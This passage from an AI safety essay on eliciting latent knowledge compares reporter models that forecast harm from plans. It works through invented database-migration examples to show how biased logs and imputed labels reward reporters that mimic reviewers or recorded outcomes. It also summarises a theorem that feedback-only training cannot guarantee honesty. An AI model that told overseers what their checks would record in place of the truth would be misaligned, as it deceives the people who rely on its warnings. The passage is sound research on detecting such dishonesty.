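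A rating given after the outcome is still a judgement, though, and so is an engineer's entry of "no data lost". Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues consider a log in which reviewers rejected some plans and protected others. The comparison below is an inference from their arguments and from the biases described earlier. All four reporters make their forecast before the plan runs:

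- The *direct translator* forecasts whether the plan would cause harm if it ran as proposed.
- The *foresight simulator* forecasts harm as a reviewer would after reading the plan and the world model's visible predictions.
- The *hindsight simulator* forecasts whether a reviewer would conclude that there had been harm after watching the plan run as proposed.
- The *record predictor* forecasts what the log's outcome field will contain, given the way people responded to warnings when the training data were made.

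The table shows how each reporter does on three groups of plans: those executed without a safeguard, those rejected, and those executed with a safeguard. "Fits" means that the labels give no reason to prefer another reporter.

| Plans and their labels | Direct translator | Foresight simulator | Hindsight simulator | Record predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed without a safeguard, outcome recorded | Fits | Loses on harms that reviewers failed to foresee | Fits | Fits |
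| Rejected, no label | No constraint | No constraint | No constraint | No constraint |
| Rejected, reviewer's guess as label | Loses where it disagrees with the guess | Fits | Loses where it disagrees with the guess | Fits if the guess is in the outcome field |
| Executed with a safeguard that prevented harm, safeguard not an input | Loses | Loses if reviewers foresaw the danger | Loses | Fits |
| The same, with the safeguard as an input | Fits | Fits if reviewers judge the safeguard well | Fits | Fits |

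The plans executed without safeguards are the best evidence against the foresight simulator. Reviewers approved all of them, so they either missed each resulting harm or thought it unlikely. These harms count against the simulator only if the world model had information that the reviewers lacked. If reviewers correctly put the risk of every plan at 5%, and the world model could not predict which plans were riskier either, the simulator would do as well as the direct translator.

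Rejected plans without labels don't affect the loss, so a reporter could translate directly for routine-looking plans and copy the reviewers' judgement for alarming ones, and nobody could tell from the log.

Filling in those labels with reviewers' guesses can make things worse. Take the server company's 780 executed and 220 rejected plans, but suppose that the world model now has some information that the reviewers lack. Reviewers put the risk of every executed plan at 5%. The world model's information separates them into 60 plans with a 50% risk and 720 with a 2.5% risk. On these plans, the foresight simulator's total expected squared error exceeds the direct translator's by

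$$60\times 0.45^2 + 720\times 0.025^2 = 12.6 .$$

For each rejected plan, the world model's information implies a risk of 42%, but the reviewers guess 70%. With these guesses as labels, the direct translator's squared error exceeds the foresight simulator's by $220\times 0.28^2 \approx 17.2$. The foresight simulator therefore has the lower squared error over the whole data set, although every label on an executed plan is correct. A reporter that switched between the two methods would have a lower error than either.

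Using only the guesses that experts agree on removes much of the random error but keeps the errors that experts share, which are the ones a simulator can learn. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the observed data alone can't rule out such shared errors.

The record predictor does better than the direct translator on plans that a safeguard made safe, because the log contains "no harm" for a plan that would have done harm by itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a similar problem with the child-maltreatment hotline. The outcome can be recorded only if a social worker visits, but the visit may itself reduce the risk to the child. If the team makes the safeguard an input, the direct translator does as well as the record predictor but no better, since the record predictor can use the same input.

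### Plans that tell the four apart

Even if the log contains no guesses and records every safeguard, the direct translator, the hindsight simulator and the record predictor all fit it. To find out which one it has, a team must test the reporter on plans where the three forecasts differ and where the team can safely learn the outcome. The team could build such plans in a sandbox where engineers plant faults and record them, much as the operator described by Christiano and colleagues knows which weakness he used.

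In an invented example, a company tests a reporter on 400 database moves, 100 of each of four kinds:

- *Hidden fault.* The script looks routine but corrupts the data, and anyone who opens the database afterwards can see it.
- *False alarm.* The script deletes a folder called "backup", which worries reviewers, but the folder holds only an unused old copy.
- *Usually protected.* The script is visibly dangerous, and in the past reviewers always made a backup first, so the log contains almost no losses.
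- *Unseen loss.* The script looks routine and drops some old records that the company's usual check afterwards does not cover. The engineers find the loss by comparing every row with the original.

The company runs every move in the sandbox without a safeguard. Nobody has used these plans in training, and neither the reviewers nor the planner sees the forecasts. The table gives the share of moves that lost data, the average forecast an ideal version of each reporter would make, and the average forecast of the reporter under test.

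| Kind of plan | Lost data | Direct translator | Foresight simulator | Hindsight simulator | Record predictor | Reporter under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | 90% | 90% | 5% | 90% | 90% | 84% |
| False alarm | 5% | 5% | 90% | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Usually protected | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 5% | 80% |
| Unseen loss | 90% | 90% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 8% |

This reporter behaves like a hindsight simulator. A low forecast for hidden faults or a high one for false alarms would have suggested that it was copying reviewers' opinions, perhaps because someone had filled in labels for rejected plans. A low forecast for the plans that are usually protected would have suggested that it was predicting records. In that case, the company would have needed to check whether the reporter's inputs included the backup.

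The 8% may also arise because the world model doesn't represent the missing records. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure of the reporter only if the model represents the right one. The clearest sign of this is that the model correctly predicts an event's visible consequences while the reporter answers that the event didn't happen. The company could therefore use the world model to predict the result of the row-by-row comparison. If it predicts a mismatch, the model contains the information and the reporter isn't using it. If it predicts a match, the company needs a better world model.

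A graded series of plans can make the test sharper. The idea comes from a contest proposal in which a thief puts a screen in front of the SmartVault's camera, a little faster on each attempt. At some speed the screen goes up between two frames, so the video no longer shows it being put up. The theft hardly changes from one attempt to the next, so the direct translator's answer shouldn't change much either, but the human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe" at that speed.

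In the database case, engineers could write scripts that always lose 1,000, 100 or 10 rows. If the usual check looks at a random 1% of rows, it will find at least one missing row almost always when 1,000 are lost, 63% of the time when 100 are lost and 10% of the time when 10 are lost. Every script loses data, so a direct translator's forecasts would stay close to 100%, while a hindsight simulator's would fall with the check's detection rate.

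The proposal was to penalise reporters during training for sudden jumps in their answers when the world model's internal state changes only slightly. The Alignment Research Center objects that a small internal change can represent a large change in the world. For example, a model that stores facts as sentences can reverse one by inserting "not". This objection doesn't apply to the test, because the engineers know how many rows each script loses.

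Passing all these tests would rule out the simulators the company thought of. But a simulator of a reviewer who compares every row would also pass, and it would miss any harm that this comparison misses. Such harms matter more than they would if plans were chosen at random, because a planner that searches for plans with low forecasts of harm will tend to find plans that cause them.

### A proof that feedback cannot guarantee honesty

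Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn part of this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the environment with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which, with separate nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. The agent answers questions about the environment, and its reward can depend only on what the developers can observe.

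An agent is *honest* if it gives the answer it considers most likely, and *truthful* if its answer is correct. The two can differ, since a football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes may honestly make a false call. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. One might therefore expect that rewarding true answers in training will produce an honest agent.

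Their next two theorems show how this can fail. An *evaluator*, which may be a person or any other mechanism, rewards the agent when its answer matches the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the maximum reward is dishonest, because it gives the evaluator's answer even when it believes a different one. Random mistakes need not have this effect. A team that fills in labels with reviewers' predictable exaggerations would be in this situation, except that the theorem assumes the agent's answer affects only its reward. The theorem therefore fits forecasts that nobody sees better than warnings that people act on.

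The other theorem covers an evaluator that is always right in training. The proof compares two goals: giving the answer most likely to be true, and giving the answer the evaluator will give. In training these are always the same answer, so an agent with either goal earns the maximum reward. But if the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside the training data, the two goals lead to different answers there. A training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that do equally well in training if, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Such a strategy could therefore produce the agent that imitates the evaluator.

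The same reasoning applies to a company that has removed both biases from its log. The evaluator is now the whole process the company uses to fill in the outcome field. Suppose the company has run a random sample of every kind of repairable plan, without safeguards, and recorded each outcome correctly. The sample will still lack plans with irreversible consequences. The theorem's condition is met if the process would record "no harm" for some plan outside the sample that does harm, for instance because the damage appears after the last check or the plan disables a sensor. An honest reporter and one that predicts the company's records could then do equally well on all the available data. Friedl and colleagues don't discuss logs of plans, so this application is an inference.

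The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. It proves that a dishonest agent is possible but doesn't establish how likely one is. It assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so it leaves out the problem of translating between a world model's concepts and human ones. It also covers only single best answers, not probabilities. If a plan has a 40% risk of harm, the answer that counts as honest is "no harm", which would be little use to a reviewer. The argument seems to carry over to probabilities, since two forecasting rules can also agree on every training plan and differ on other plans, but the paper doesn't prove this.

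### Looking inside the reporter

Friedl and colleagues limit their conclusion to training strategies that use feedback and depend only on the agent's behaviour. It does not cover methods that examine how a reporter computes its answer, and they suggest feedback from interpretability methods for future work. The theorem may also not apply when a training method has a known *inductive bias*, a tendency to find some solutions before others that fit equally well. If developers knew that their method reliably found direct translators first, the method would no longer be indifferent. They would need to know this rather than hope for it, because the definition of indifference depends on what the developers know.

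The contest produced many ideas of both kinds, and the Alignment Research Center found a possible failure for each. One idea was to penalise a reporter for reading many parts of the world model's internal state, on the theory that the facts about a diamond take up less room than everything a person would see. But predicting what a person will believe sometimes requires reading fewer parts than working out what is true. Another idea was to reward reporters whose answers differ between two situations that look identical on camera. A human simulator could get this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among explanations that a person would find plausible.

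These failures are thought experiments that describe a reporter that would score well under the rule, but they don't show that training would produce it. The Alignment Research Center deliberately looks for methods that work in the worst case, but a team choosing between two ways of training a reporter can accept a weaker standard. It can train a reporter each way on the same log and compare the two on hidden faults, false alarms, usually protected plans and unseen losses. But each time the team picks the reporter with the better score, the test plans become part of the training data, and a reporter that simulates the company's checks gets another chance to pass. The team should therefore keep some kinds of planted fault out of every comparison until it has made its final choice.
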